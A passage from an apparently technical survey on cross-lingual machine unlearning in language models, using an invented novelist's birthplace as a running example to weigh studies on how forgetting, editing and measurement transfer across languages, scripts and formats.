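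The boundaries aren't sharp. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) examined two million features (recurring patterns of activity) in the same model and found 540 specific to a language, mostly in the middle to late layers. Features shared by 9 to 15 languages were mostly in the early to middle layers, a little earlier than the picture places the shared part.

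Similar activity across languages doesn't prove that the model uses that activity in the same way, so experiments that change the activity and observe the output are more convincing. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) did this with four models and 15 languages, and found that the models reuse the same mechanisms across languages. However, it tested grammar, such as subject-verb agreement, and the other studies used common words and whole sentences. A model could represent the English and Russian questions about Velling very similarly and still use partly different weights to answer them.

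### What the picture predicts

The model should lose the birthplace in every language if unlearning weakens it in the shared middle layers, but should still be able to give it in Russian if unlearning changes only the late layers that produce English.

Languages can share spellings, though. "Gdynia" is the same string in English and Turkish, so a change in the late layers that suppresses it could affect both languages and miss the Cyrillic "Гдыня". Similarly, a change in the early layers that responds to "Nora Velling" may not respond to "Нора Веллинг". The effect of script on unlearning is therefore compatible with a change in either the early or the late layers.

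### Learning, unlearning and asking in five languages

Xiang and colleagues varied the language in which a model learned the facts, the language in which it unlearned them and the language of the questions. They used English and four languages chosen to separate the effects of script and language family. German shares both with English, Turkish shares only the script, Russian shares only the family, and Chinese shares neither.

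For each language, they fine-tuned a separate copy of Qwen2.5-7B and of Google's Gemma2-9B on the TOFU authors. They then made each copy unlearn two of the 200 authors in one language at a time, and repeated this with five different choices of authors. Their main method was preference training towards "I don't know". They scored the replies with a separate model that checks whether the reply and the right answer imply each other. Its results matched human evaluators' judgements in 85% to 93% of cases, depending on the language.

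These are Qwen's scores, out of 100, on questions about the unlearned authors in the language in which it had learned the facts:

| Learned in | Before unlearning | After English unlearning | After Chinese | After German | After Russian | After Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 93 | 3 | 86 | 76 | 80 | 77 |
| Chinese | 82 | 82 | 5 | 84 | 84 | 88 |
| German | 90 | 49 | 87 | 4 | 80 | 82 |
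| Russian | 95 | 85 | 89 | 84 | 5 | 92 |
| Turkish | 99 | 44 | 82 | 70 | 83 | 4 |

An English test can be misleading when a model learned the facts in German. Unlearning in English lowered the score on English questions from 16 to 3, but the German score was still 49.

The English score of 3 doesn't prove complete removal either, because the study has no reference model. A model that had learned the facts in Chinese scored 8 on English questions before any unlearning, probably in part by guessing. A refusal scores close to zero, so a fall to 3 may partly be because the model stopped guessing.

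English unlearning lowered the Turkish score by 55 points, even though the Turkish-trained model had scored only 11 on English questions. Xiang and colleagues see this as a sign of shared concepts, because unlearning with English questions apparently affected facts that the model could hardly state in English. But English unlearning had no effect on facts learned in Chinese and little on those learned in Russian. The authors' names are spelled the same in English, German and Turkish, which could explain part of this pattern without shared meaning. It can't explain all of it, because Turkish unlearning lowered the German score by only 8 points.

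Xiang and colleagues also report that unlearning transfers best from languages with a lot of training text, which they identify as English and Chinese. The table supports this only for English. Unlearning in Chinese lowered scores by 7 points on facts learned in English and 17 points on facts learned in Turkish, while unlearning in German lowered them by 17 and 29 points. The researchers report similar patterns for Gemma, and for gradient ascent and NPO.

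### Facts learned in several languages at once

A second set of runs, in which Qwen learned the same facts in three languages, is closer to Velling's case. When the languages were English, Chinese and Russian, all three scores started between 87 and 97. Unlearning the facts in English lowered the English score by 93 points, the Chinese score by 9 and the Russian score by 4. When the languages were English, German and Russian, the scores fell by 91, 47 and 10 points, respectively.

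The model's German score fell by about half whether it had learned the facts only in German or also in English. Its Chinese and Russian scores fell by about a tenth or less in both situations. In this study, the script mattered more than whether the model had learned the facts in the language used for unlearning.

In the model trained in English, Chinese and Russian, unlearning in Chinese alone lowered the English score by 10 points, and unlearning in Russian alone lowered it by 9. Unlearning in both lowered it by 37 points, with a margin of error of 11, compared with about 19 if the two effects had simply added up. This is harder to explain if each language stores facts separately. The combined run may have weakened something that all three languages use, but it also had twice as many forget examples, so the larger drop may just be due to more training.

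### Asking in one language and answering in another

If the late layers are the obstacle, a model should do better when it can answer in the language it learned the fact in. Xiang and colleagues tested this before unlearning by asking questions in one language and telling the model to reply in another. For facts learned in English, replying in English raised the score from 11 to 72 on German questions and from 15 to 45 on Russian ones. The model could often process the question and retrieve the fact, but failed to state it in the language of the question.

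The gains were much smaller in other cases. When facts were learned in German, the gain on Russian questions was only 5 points, so the writing wasn't the only difficulty. The gains for facts learned in Chinese were all between 10 and 12 points.

These scores also help to explain the uneven reach of English unlearning:

| Facts learned in | English question, answer in the language of learning | Points lost in that language after English unlearning |
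|---|---|---|
| German | 49 | 41 |
| Turkish | 44 | 55 |
| Russian | 32 | 10 |
| Chinese | 19 | 0 |

English unlearning had the most effect where English questions could already retrieve the facts. That makes sense, because training on an English question mainly changes the weights that the question activates. Across all 20 pairs of languages, Xiang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.50 between the gain from changing the answer language and the transfer of unlearning. Before the removal, an auditor could ask for Velling's birthplace in English and request the answer in Russian. If the model can't give it, English unlearning will probably leave the Russian answer intact.

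### What unlearning changes inside the model

To find out where unlearning takes effect, Xiang and colleagues compared the hidden state at the last token of each question with that of its translation, layer by layer. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. Even unrelated questions had high similarity, so only the differences between the curves of similarity across layers are informative.

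In the model that had learned the facts in English, the representations of translated questions stayed similar through most of the layers. The similarity dropped sharply in the late layers, where the model prepares to write in different languages. The drop was smaller when the model had to answer every question in English. Unlearning left the similarity almost unchanged in the early and middle layers but changed it in the late ones. Xiang and colleagues conclude that unlearning leaves the shared representation largely intact and acts mainly on the layers that produce the answer. Much of the suppressed knowledge could also be recovered from the unlearned models.

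The similarity between translations would also stay the same if unlearning moved both vectors together. The researchers checked this by comparing each question's vector before and after unlearning, and again found little change until the late layers. But when they plotted the vectors along the two directions in which they vary most, the vectors for the Chinese questions had clearly moved by layer 10, well before the late layers. The vectors also hadn't returned to where they were before the model learned the facts.

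"Largely intact" describes the overall direction of the vectors. A single fact may affect only a small part of a vector with thousands of numbers, so removing it could leave the cosine almost unchanged. Xiang and colleagues warn that similar vectors don't prove that a model is retrieving the same fact. Two unlearning methods, MUTE and subspace removal, build on the idea of a shared middle and test it more directly by changing chosen parts of the model.

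### Different neurons for the same fact

Other researchers looked for separate storage by comparing individual neurons, the single numbers that make up a layer's activity. *Tracing the Roots of Facts in Multilingual Language Models* (Zhao, Yoshinaga and Oba, 2024) studied multilingual BERT, a small model that fills in blanks and learned from Wikipedia in 103 languages. The researchers gave the model sentences such as "William Pitt the Younger used to work in ____" in many languages. For each fact the model got right, they picked out the neurons whose activity differed most from its average for other facts with the same relation.

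For the sentence about Pitt, English and German activated similar neurons, as did Indonesian and Malay, but the neurons differed between the two pairs. One fact can therefore have both shared and separate patterns, depending on which languages are compared. Across the 30 languages in which the model did best, the lists of the 50 most active neurons had an average overlap of 0.24 on the Jaccard index, which is the number of neurons in both lists divided by the number in either. This means that two lists shared about 19 of their 50 neurons on average.

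Zhao and colleagues then searched each language's Wikipedia for passages that named both the subject and the object. If the model knew a fact in a language whose Wikipedia had no such passage, it might have transferred the fact from another language. Together with the neuron patterns, this gave three types of fact:

- independent facts, with different active neurons in different languages
- shared facts, with similar neurons and text in each language to learn from
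- transferred facts, with similar neurons but no matching text in one of the languages

Many of the apparent transfers were easy guesses, such as that Sega owns Sega Sports R&D or that someone called Go Hyeon-jeong speaks Korean. After the researchers set these aside, a few apparent transfers remained, in languages such as Albanian and Slovenian. Some of these may not be transfers either, because a search for exact names misses other spellings and grammatical endings.

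The study shows that activity differs between languages, but the researchers didn't switch any neurons off to see whether the answers depended on them. The model also filled in only 19% of the blanks correctly in English and 1.3% in Japanese, so the findings may not apply to current models.

### Different parts for different request forms

*LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* includes the missing kind of test, but for request forms rather than languages. Its first experiment tracked facts across 105 checkpoints saved during the training of OLMo-3-7B. If all request forms draw on one store, a fact the model can give in one form should also appear in any other form it can already handle. This prediction failed in 47.9% of the 1,031 fact-form combinations that could test it, and in about half for a model with 32 billion weights.

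Some of these failures may come from weak learning. Facts that the model first got right in multiple choice or a similar recognition task spread to other forms much less often than facts it first produced unaided. Recognising an answer takes less knowledge than recalling it, so the model may not yet have learned those facts well.

In the second experiment, the researchers searched four models for small sets of neurons and attention heads (which carry information between words) that the model needed to recall a fact in only one form of request. They then switched each set off. In OLMo-2-7B, for facts about countries' official languages, this lowered accuracy on the targeted fact and form by 29% to 89%. Accuracy on the same fact in other forms, and on other facts in the same form, fell by at most 8%.

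They also tried the reverse. They hid the country's name in the question, which made the model fail, and then restored the activity of only the selected parts. This brought back 69% to 102% of the lost accuracy, so the selected parts carried most of what the model needed to answer.

This is strong evidence that some parts of a model help produce one fact in response to one form of request. It doesn't show that the model lacks a store shared across forms, because the search penalised any set of parts whose removal damaged answers to other forms, and so would have tended to pass over a part that every form needed. The paper also says its method can't count how many sets of parts encode a fact.

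One test suggests that the model can combine these parts when it reasons before answering. In Gemma-2-9B, switching off the parts for one form lowered accuracy by 20% to 72% when the model answered directly, but by 12% to 30% when it reasoned first. Switching off the parts for a different form lowered accuracy more when the model reasoned first than when it answered directly. A model that no longer gives Velling's birthplace when asked directly might therefore still find it through reasoning.

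All of these tests kept the language the same. The paper says the question of whether a model uses different parameters for the same fact in different languages is largely unanswered.

### Editing a fact in one language

Model editing allows a more direct test. An edit changes the weights of chosen layers so that the model gives a new answer, for example that Velling was born in Gdańsk. Because researchers know exactly where they made the change, they can measure how far its effect extends to other languages.

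Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing*, edited facts in English and tested them in four other languages. The table gives the percentage of cases in which Llama 3.1 8B then found the new answer more likely than the old one, for one of their two datasets:

| Editing method | English | German | Hindi | Urdu | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
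| AlphaEdit | 97.0 | 89.6 | 58.7 | 54.1 | 57.9 |
| ROME | 50.8 | 72.6 | 49.6 | 46.7 | 33.6 |

AlphaEdit's edits carried over well to German but much less to the other three languages. ROME did better in German than in English, which is hard to explain if an edit simply weakens outside the language it was made in. The table would be easier to interpret with the rates before editing, which were probably low, since a third method that hardly worked even in English scored between 1% and 13%.

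To explain the losses, Verma and colleagues compared the change that an English edit makes to a layer's output, $r_1$, with the change that an edit in the other language would make, $r_2$. They split $r_2$ into a part along $r_1$, with relative length $\gamma$, and a part at right angles to it, $r_2^\perp$. If $\alpha$ is the share of the English edit that takes effect when the prompt is in the other language, the remaining gap is

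$$\frac{\lVert r_2-\alpha r_1\rVert^2}{\lVert r_1\rVert^2}=(\gamma-\alpha)^2+\frac{\lVert r_2^\perp\rVert^2}{\lVert r_1\rVert^2}$$

For ROME edits at layer 20, $\alpha$ was 0.21 in German but only 0.025 in Hindi, so a Hindi prompt barely triggered the English edit. The change also pointed largely in the wrong direction. In German, $\gamma$ was 0.47 and the relative length of the part at right angles was 0.91. These averages make the two terms about 0.07 and 0.83, so the second accounts for over 90% of the gap, and strengthening the English edit would not close it. Choosing the best of seven layers separately for each fact reduced the mismatch, but it was still large.

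They then trained the model to represent the same subjects more similarly across languages, which raised $\alpha$ to 0.86 in German and 0.62 in Hindi, but the edits still didn't transfer consistently better. With ROME, success rose from 47% to 59% in Urdu and from 34% to 40% in Chinese, but stayed at about 50% in Hindi and fell from 73% to 61% in German. These results suggest that a lack of shared representation wasn't the main obstacle. The training also made the model worse at a general language task.

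The geometry was only weakly related to behaviour, with a correlation of at most 0.22 between the size of the gap and the loss in performance. Verma and colleagues stress that their results apply to one family of editing methods and don't rule out shared representations. The layers where an edit works best may not be the ones from which the model retrieves the fact.

In *CLM-Bench*, Hu, Zhou and Xiao (2026) found even less transfer between Chinese and English. They made 1,000 edits to Llama 3 8B with a method called MEMIT. After Chinese edits, the model scored 63% in Chinese and 20% in English. After English edits, it scored 75% in English and 44% in Chinese. The MEMIT edits probably had almost no effect in the other language, since the scores there were about the same as with another method that seems to have changed almost nothing. That method left scores of about 43% in Chinese and 20%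 in English, whichever language the researchers edited in.

Hu and colleagues also compared the weight changes in one layer. The Chinese and English edits had a cosine similarity of at most 0.042, and an edit made in both languages was almost exactly the sum of the two single-language edits. They conclude that the model stores knowledge in separate subspaces for each language. But an editing method may write a new fact separately for each language even if the model learned the original in a shared form. Transfer also depends on the method. *Mitigating Negative Interference in Multilingual Sequential Knowledge Editing through Null-Space Constraints* (2025) reports that edits made with its method, LangEdit, can propagate to other languages.

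### Weighing the two pictures

When the model had learned a fact only in English, a German question still often led to the right English answer, which is hard to explain if each language has a completely separate store. But a single shared store doesn't easily account for the facts learned in both English and Russian, since unlearning them in English lowered the Russian score by only 4 points.

The two accounts are compatible if a model processes questions from different languages in shared middle layers but can learn more than one link to the answer. A Russian question could then pass through those layers to a link learned from English text, while Russian text would add another link. That fits the much larger remainder that Skow and colleagues found for facts learned in six languages.

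It is less clear that unlearning works mainly by changing how the model generates the answer. In the romanised Hindi experiment, the answer was always in Devanagari, but unlearning suppressed it much more when the question was in the same script as the forget set. If unlearning had changed only how the model generated the answer, it should have worked equally well for both scripts. At least in that experiment, which used different methods from the one Xiang and colleagues mainly used, unlearning must have depended on how the model processed the question.

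A better test would apply the switching-off experiment to languages. Researchers could teach one model invented facts, some in English only, some in Russian only and others in both, then search for the parts that each English answer needs. The search should not penalise damage to Russian, since that would favour parts that only English uses. They would then switch those parts off and ask for the same facts in Russian. If the languages share a store, accuracy should fall about as far in Russian as in English, even for facts learned in both. If the model learned separate links, Russian accuracy should fall mainly for facts learned only in English.

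The same model could be used to test where an unlearning change has to be made. One copy would unlearn in English by changing only its middle layers, and another by changing only its late layers, until both had the same residual access in English. If the middle layers hold a link shared by both languages, the first copy should have less residual access in Russian. If both copies keep the Russian answers equally well, choosing different layers won't make up for leaving Russian out of the forget set.

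## Choosing the languages, layers and texts to unlearn with

A developer must decide whether the model should forget Nora Velling's birthplace in Russian before adding Russian questions to the forget set. She asked for it to be removed from the model, so the developer should remove it in every language. But a publisher that owns only the German rights to a book might ask the developer to remove only the German text.

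### Every language, or only one

Shao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer*, test these two aims separately with a benchmark called CLLPU. Its facts come from Wikipedia pages about events after Llama 3.1's release, so the model is unlikely to know them already. Each target topic has a neighbour with the same kinds of facts. Hurricane Helene's neighbour, for example, is Hurricane Milton, another Atlantic storm of 2024. The benchmark has 800 matched pairs of facts in ten languages.

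The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on targets and neighbours in all ten languages. They then unlearned the targets in one language at a time, with retain examples about the neighbours in that same language. These are the results for four of the six methods when the aim was to remove the targets everywhere, as word overlap with the right answers (ROUGE-L, out of 100):

| Model | Targets, unlearning language | Targets, other languages | Neighbours, unlearning language | Neighbours, other languages |
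|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 76.6 | 76.6 | 76.3 | 76.3 |
| Reference model | 20.8 | 20.8 | 76.3 | 76.3 |
| Gradient ascent | 1.9 | 4.4 | 2.0 | 4.7 |
| Gradient difference | 7.4 | 14.4 | 23.1 | 21.4 |
| NPO | 8.1 | 11.1 | 73.9 | 39.1 |
| SimNPO | 14.7 | 16.4 | 77.9 | 43.3 |

Shao and colleagues conclude that forgetting spreads incompletely, because the targets scored higher in the other languages than in the unlearning language. But every method scored below the reference model even in the other languages. If we calculate SimNPO's result the same way as residual access, we get (16.4 − 20.8)/(76.6 − 20.8), or about −0.08, so on average it removed more than it needed to.

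That looks far better than the 72% to 88% that remained when Skow and colleagues unlearned facts in one of six languages, but much of the apparent forgetting in other languages seems to have been general damage. NPO hardly changed the neighbours' score in the unlearning language but lowered it from 76.3 to 39.1 in the others. If a model that had never trained on the neighbours would also score about 21, the unlearned model kept only a third of what it had learned about them. NPO also cut accuracy on Belebele, a multilingual reading test, from 80.9% to 56.7%.

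Some failures are also not visible in the averages. After unlearning with gradient difference in Bengali, the model still scored 51.9 on the targets in English, whereas unlearning with the same method in English left it with a score of 0.9 in Bengali.

None of the six methods confined the removal to one language. The model scored 80.7 on the targeted facts in the other languages before unlearning, and at most 17.9 afterwards. This was a hard test, because the training included no examples in the languages the model was supposed to keep. A retain set with the same facts in those languages might work better.

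A general benchmark can miss most of this damage. In the one-language test, gradient ascent left Belebele accuracy at 78.7% while the neighbours' score in the unlearning language fell from 82.7 to 7.8. The retain set for Velling should therefore include birthplaces of similar novelists in every language where the model's answers matter.

### What it costs to use every language

The obvious way to remove a fact everywhere is to write forget examples in every language. Skow and colleagues tried this on nine models that had each learned the TOFU facts in six languages:

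| Forget examples in | Answers that reveal the fact in full | Gibberish answers | Likelihood lost on retained facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 55.3% | 3.1% | 0.129 |
| Best three languages | 19.6% | 12.9% | 0.105 |
| All six languages | 13.7% | 16.9% | 0.130 |

The table only weakly supports the researchers' claim that unlearning with all the languages does too much damage. Using all six loses no more of the facts the model should retain than using English alone, and the three-language row has an advantage because the researchers picked those sets after seeing the results. The gibberish figures cover only answers about the unlearned facts, so they don't show how well the model writes about anything else.

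A developer working with six languages and good translations could reasonably use all six. With 174 languages and scripts, the developer has to choose a few, because every deletion request would otherwise need 174 translations, many into languages with few qualified translators.

### How COVER picks a few languages

Skow and colleagues propose COVER, a method for selecting a small set of languages from which unlearning should spread to the rest. The selection requires only harmless questions translated into all the candidate languages, not forget examples.

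The first step compares the model's hidden states at the last token of each question. Let $a(i,j)$ be the cosine similarity between question $i$ in language $s$ and question $j$ in language $t$, averaged over the layers. The margin for question $i$ is its similarity to its own translation minus its similarity to the closest wrong question:

$$\delta(i) = a(i,i) - \max_{j\neq i} a(i,j)$$

If an English question has a similarity of 0.82 to its Russian translation and 0.70 to the nearest other Russian question, the margin is 0.12. The subtraction matters because even unrelated questions have similar hidden states. Averaging the margins over all questions gives one value, $M_{s\to t}$, for each ordered pair of languages.

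The second step scores every possible set of $K$ languages. Each language outside the set gets the best margin that any language in the set has towards it, and the set's score is the average of these best margins. In this invented example with four languages, the rows are the languages used for unlearning:

| | English | German | Russian | Ukrainian | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | – | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
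| German | 0.36 | – | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Russian | 0.12 | 0.10 | – | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| Ukrainian | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.30 | – | 0.16 |

English and German have the highest averages. With $K = 2$, choosing them leaves Russian with a best margin of 0.20 and Ukrainian with 0.15, for a score of 0.175. Choosing English and Russian instead leaves German with 0.40 and Ukrainian with 0.35, for a score of 0.375, the highest of the six pairs. German adds little to English because the two mostly cover the same languages.

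A real run with Tiny Aya showed a similar pattern. English was the best single language and Japanese the worst, yet the best pair was Japanese and Russian. However, a single run can be misleading. In one run with Qwen, the best set of three languages left only 8% of the original gap in the other three. Across five runs with the training data in different orders, every set of three left an average of at least 34%.

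The researchers call the method up to this point fixed coverage. Full COVER describes each language set by six numbers, such as the average and the lowest of its best margins, and weights these numbers according to how 180 earlier sets performed.

### What COVER gains

Skow and colleagues tested COVER on two new TOFU forget sets, choosing three languages ($K = 3$) from English, Arabic, Hausa, Hindi, Nepali and Swahili. Compared with the average over all 20 possible sets of three, COVER lowered mean residual access in the left-out languages by 7.8% to 27.3%. Full COVER chose the same languages as fixed coverage for Aya and Qwen, so its extra training changed the choice only for Llama. Llama also had the smallest reduction, 7.8%, or 3.8 percentage points with a standard deviation of 6.9. Reusing the best set from an earlier request lowered Llama's residual access by 11.3 points.

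These gains are relative, and after COVER the left-out languages still had between 27% and 45% of the original gap. In a separate test of written answers in all six languages, including those used for unlearning, about a quarter of answers still revealed the fact in full. For Llama, COVER did better on this test than unlearning in the three strongest single languages (25.7% against 32.4%), while for Qwen the two tied. Finding the three strongest languages also took 18 trial runs per model, which COVER doesn't need.

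The gains were much smaller on real text. This test used 100 news documents with human translations in eight languages from LORELEI, a collection for research on languages with little data. COVER lowered residual access by 6.1% for Aya and 2.6% for Qwen when prompts came from the start of a document, and by 2.0% and 0.9% when they came from the middle. For prompts from the start, the absolute and relative gains together imply that about 70% of the gap remained for Aya and more than 80% for Qwen. Aya's text on retained documents also moved further from the originals.

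For Velling, the developer should search the training data before using COVER. The model learned her birthplace from English and Russian text, and Lu and Koehn removed nearly all the false claims when their forget set combined English with the language of the false articles. The developer can therefore include both English and Russian, and use COVER to choose a third language from the sets that contain both.

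### Changing only the middle layers

If a developer changes only the shared middle layers, unlearning with a small forget set might also work in languages the developer never trained on. *Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Models* (Li, Chandrasekaran and Yu, 2026) presents MUTE, a method based on this idea.

MUTE gives each layer two scores. The first, centered kernel alignment (CKA), measures how similarly a layer arranges the same questions in two languages. It compares the similarities between every pair of questions in one language with those in the other. A value of 1 means the arrangements are identical, apart from rotation and overall scale. MUTE averages CKA over all pairs of languages.

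The second score, LRDS, measures whether a layer groups text by language. It is the average similarity between different questions in the same language minus the average similarity between different questions in different languages. A value near zero means language makes little difference to how similar two questions are.

The method keeps the layers whose CKA is at least average and whose LRDS is at most a chosen multiple of the lowest value. For Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, this leaves layers 8 to 23. The developer then unlearns in only one of those layers, with the rest of the model frozen. For RMU and SimNPO, Li and colleagues chose layer 9, the earliest layer at which CKA peaks. For SLUG, which makes a single large update, they chose layer 20, the deepest layer they considered suitable.

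They first fine-tuned each model on exam questions in several languages. Then they unlearned high-school chemistry with questions in English, Spanish and Portuguese, using history and law as the retain set, and tested Llama in German, French, Hindi and Italian as well. These are the averages for RMU over all seven languages:

| Layer changed | Chemistry answers correct | History and law answers correct |
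|---|---|---|
| None | 74.9% | 59.1% |
| 2 | 1.0% | 21.9% |
| 9 | 1.3% | 54.7% |
| 16 | 0.0% | 57.3% |
| 30 | 74.0% | 59.1% |

Unlearning at layer 2 cut German history and law scores from 58% to 1%. At layer 30, unlearning didn't work even in English. Unlearning in the middle layers removed chemistry in all seven languages and preserved most other knowledge, a strong result for languages that had no forget examples.

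The choice of layer mattered much less with SimNPO. Accuracy after unlearning at layer 9 was 0.0% on chemistry and 58.6% on history and law, and an early layer did nearly as well, with 0.7% and 55.3%. SLUG did badly even at its chosen layer, where 35.4% of the chemistry answers remained correct and accuracy on history and law fell to 31.4%.

MUTE was also less convincing on other models. On Qwen 2.5 7B, 15.8% of chemistry answers stayed correct. On BLOOM, unlearning at the chosen layer preserved 6.4% on history and law, compared with 6.0% at an early layer, but the score before unlearning was so low that there was little to preserve. The researchers set the multiple for LRDS by looking at each model's curve, choosing 2.5 for Llama, 4.4 for BLOOM and 1.5 for Qwen. A developer would have to set it the same way for a new model.

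The experiment removed a whole school subject, which is a much broader target than a single birthplace. Before any fine-tuning, Llama got 12% of the English chemistry questions right, so scores of 0% to 2% after unlearning suggest that it also disrupted how the model answers chemistry questions. Tests on history and law are too distant from chemistry to detect damage to closer subjects such as physics. The researchers compared MUTE with gradient ascent on all layers but not with RMU or SimNPO on all layers, so part of MUTE's advantage may come from the unlearning objective.

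### Removing a shared part of the weights

A developer can look for directions in the weights that matter for the fact in several languages, instead of choosing a layer. *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models* tests this with UNLEARN, the subspace method that Lizzo and Heck also used in their privacy study.

UNLEARN first finds how training on the forget data changes the weights, and reduces that change to a small number of directions, called a subspace. It compares these with the directions for other tasks to separate what they share from what is specific to the forget data. Finally, it projects the weights to remove any component along the unwanted directions.

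The paper compares seven methods on TOFU, with unlearning in English and testing in Spanish. On Llama 3, only UNLEARN passed the forget-quality threshold of 0.1, with a score of 0.197. Its utility score in Spanish fell from 0.59 to 0.51. NPO scored about $10^{-13}$ on forget quality and reduced utility to 0.09. As before, low forget quality can result from damage to the model as well as from remaining knowledge.

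Unlearning in every language except the test language usually worked better than unlearning in one language. On Llama 4, forget quality in Hindi was 0.085 after unlearning in English alone and 0.123 after unlearning in every language except Hindi. Spanish on Aya 23 was an exception, with a forget quality of 0.248 after unlearning in English alone and 0.165 after unlearning in every language except Spanish. The paper nevertheless describes the improvement as consistent for every test language.

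The researchers also split the directions into a part shared by all the languages and a part specific to each one. Removing the shared part made the model forget in every language with little loss of utility, while removing one language's specific part affected almost only that language. If this result holds up, a developer could use the shared part to delete facts in every language and a specific part to delete them in only one, which no method in CLLPU managed. But finding the shared part requires the facts in all the languages concerned, so the developer would still have to translate them.

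Differences in script are still the main weakness, and using a newer model didn't always help. After English unlearning, forget quality in romanised Hindi was 0.174 on Llama 3, which is a pass, but 0.095 on Llama 4.

### Which objective to use

No unlearning objective has performed best in every test. Gradient difference carried unlearning over to other languages most thoroughly in the Cross-Lingual Unlearning Tensor, but in CLLPU it badly damaged related facts. The two studies used different settings, and Skow and colleagues weighted the retain term five times as heavily as the forget term. Still, the CLLPU result is a reason to check related facts before relying on gradient difference to unlearn across languages.

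NPO and SimNPO preserved neighbouring facts in the unlearning language, but scores on those facts fell by about half in other languages. SimNPO seems the safer starting point for someone who can supply forget and retain examples in several languages, because its main weakness is in languages that have no such examples.

Choi and colleagues designed the LingTea method for multilingual models. Skow and colleagues describe it as a change to the retention objective, the part of training that protects other knowledge. It weights languages differently because a model performs better in some than in others. This addresses a problem in CLLPU, where retention worked in one language and failed in the other nine. However, the original tests of LingTea had no reference model.

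Another option is to weight the forget examples by language, though this can increase gibberish. Skow and colleagues gave more weight to languages they expected to influence the weakest left-out language. With examples in English, Arabic and Chinese, the share of Qwen's answers that revealed the fact in full fell from 34.4% to 25.7%, with almost no gibberish. With examples in English, Arabic and Japanese, Llama's share fell from 31.8% to 26.3%, but gibberish rose from 5.7% to 18.5%.

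### Which texts to include

The developer now has to write the examples, and results from CLLPU suggest that their exact wording may not matter much for forgetting. CLLPU unlearned one version of each question and tested three rewordings. Scores on the unlearned facts differed by at most 3.7 points between the original questions and the rewordings. Scores on the retained facts were up to 20.7 points lower when the questions were reworded, so rewordings may be even more useful in the retain set than in the forget set. Since the unlearning in CLLPU was severe, a gentler method might leave more of the facts accessible through unfamiliar wordings.

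Rewording a question is a smaller change than switching to another format, which weakened unlearning considerably on ORT. The natural response is to put several formats into the forget set and match each with a retain example:

| Format | Forget example | Retain example |
|---|---|---|
| English question | Where was Nora Velling born? Gdynia | The same question about another novelist |
| Russian question, Cyrillic | Где родилась Нора Веллинг? В Гдыне | The same question about another novelist |
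| Russian question, Latin letters | Gde rodilas Nora Velling? V Gdyne | The same question about another novelist |
| Prose | Nora Velling was born in Gdynia in 1961. | A sentence about one of her novels |
| Triple | (Nora Velling, place of birth, Gdynia) | (Nora Velling, occupation, novelist) |
| Dictionary | `{"name": "Nora Velling", "birthplace": "Gdynia"}` | The same keys for another novelist |

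The retain examples should raise the training loss when the model takes a shortcut. If every dictionary in training is in the forget set, the model can reduce its loss by getting worse at dictionaries in general. If every true-or-false question in the forget set has the answer "True", the model can learn to answer "False", which may have happened in the study of scientific claims. Some retain examples should be about Velling, so that the model doesn't forget her novels along with her birthplace, and some should have Gdynia as the correct answer to a question about someone else.

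This design is based on how the methods fail. No experiment described so far compares a mixed-format forget set with a single-format one of the same size. Jang and colleagues found that training a model on some facts in five forms helped it recall other facts in those forms. This gives some reason for optimism, but it is unknown whether forgetting spreads the same way.

Ye and colleagues' method makes the model treat one person as another, so the developer doesn't have to list formats. In principle, a question, a fill-in-the-blank sentence and a line of code about Stephen King would all lead to facts about the other person. In practice, its effect still varied with the format. The method also targets all the facts about a person, so a developer who used it for Velling would remove her novels too, though she had asked only for her birthplace to be removed.

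DUET, the method of Zhong and colleagues, trains the model to imitate a copy of itself that has been prompted to refuse questions about the unwanted topic. The copy applies the instruction to whatever format the question comes in, so the developer doesn't need to write a separate target answer for each one. But the model still has to be trained on a format or generalise to it, and DUET's published tests don't include triples, tables or code.

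A developer who uses several formats should leave at least one, such as the dictionary, out of the forget set. If the model can still complete Velling's entry in that format after unlearning, the removal probably hasn't reached other untested formats either. A developer who put every known format in the forget set would have none left for this check.

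## Measuring what is left after unlearning

Leaving the dictionary out of the forget set only helps if the auditor can tell how much the model still reveals about Nora Velling's birthplace. Common measures often give conflicting results, even for the same model. Comparing results across languages adds further errors, most of which make a removal look more successful than it is.

### Likelihood and the written answer

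Answer likelihood, the quantity behind residual access, picks up weakening that is too small to change what the model writes. It can also fall a long way while the written answer stays the same. Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *μ²-Bench*, measured both. They trained Gemma3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B on facts about 200 invented people in four languages, then unlearned 1%, 3% or 5% of the people in the same four. GPT-4o-mini judged whether each written answer meant the same as the right one. These are two of the results for the 1% forget set, both with LingTea:

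| Model and languages | Likelihood before | Likelihood after | Right answers before | Right answers after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, four Latin-script languages | 100.0% | 45.3% | 100.0% | 91.9% |
| Qwen, four languages in other scripts | 99.7% | 42.9% | 99.4% | 14.4% |

The likelihoods after unlearning are almost equal, yet Gemma still gave nearly all the answers and Qwen gave few.

The correction for length could produce such a result, because the score is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the answer's tokens. Suppose "Nora Velling was born in Gdynia" has six tokens. If the model gives each one a probability of 0.45, the score is 0.45, and the model may well still write the sentence, because each token could still be the most likely one at its position. If it gives the first five tokens a probability of 1 and "Gdynia" a probability of 0.008, the score is again about 0.45,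 but the model would rarely name the town. The auditor should therefore also record the probability of the object's tokens, in this case "Gdynia".

### Word overlap and entailment

ROUGE measures only word overlap with a reference answer. If the reference is "She was born in Gdynia", the wrong answer "She was born in Gdańsk" matches four of its five words and can score well, while the correct one-word answer "Gdynia" scores badly. Damage to the model also lowers the score. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) gives the example of quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely. The lost precision can make the writing worse and so reduce ROUGE, regardless of which facts remain in the model.

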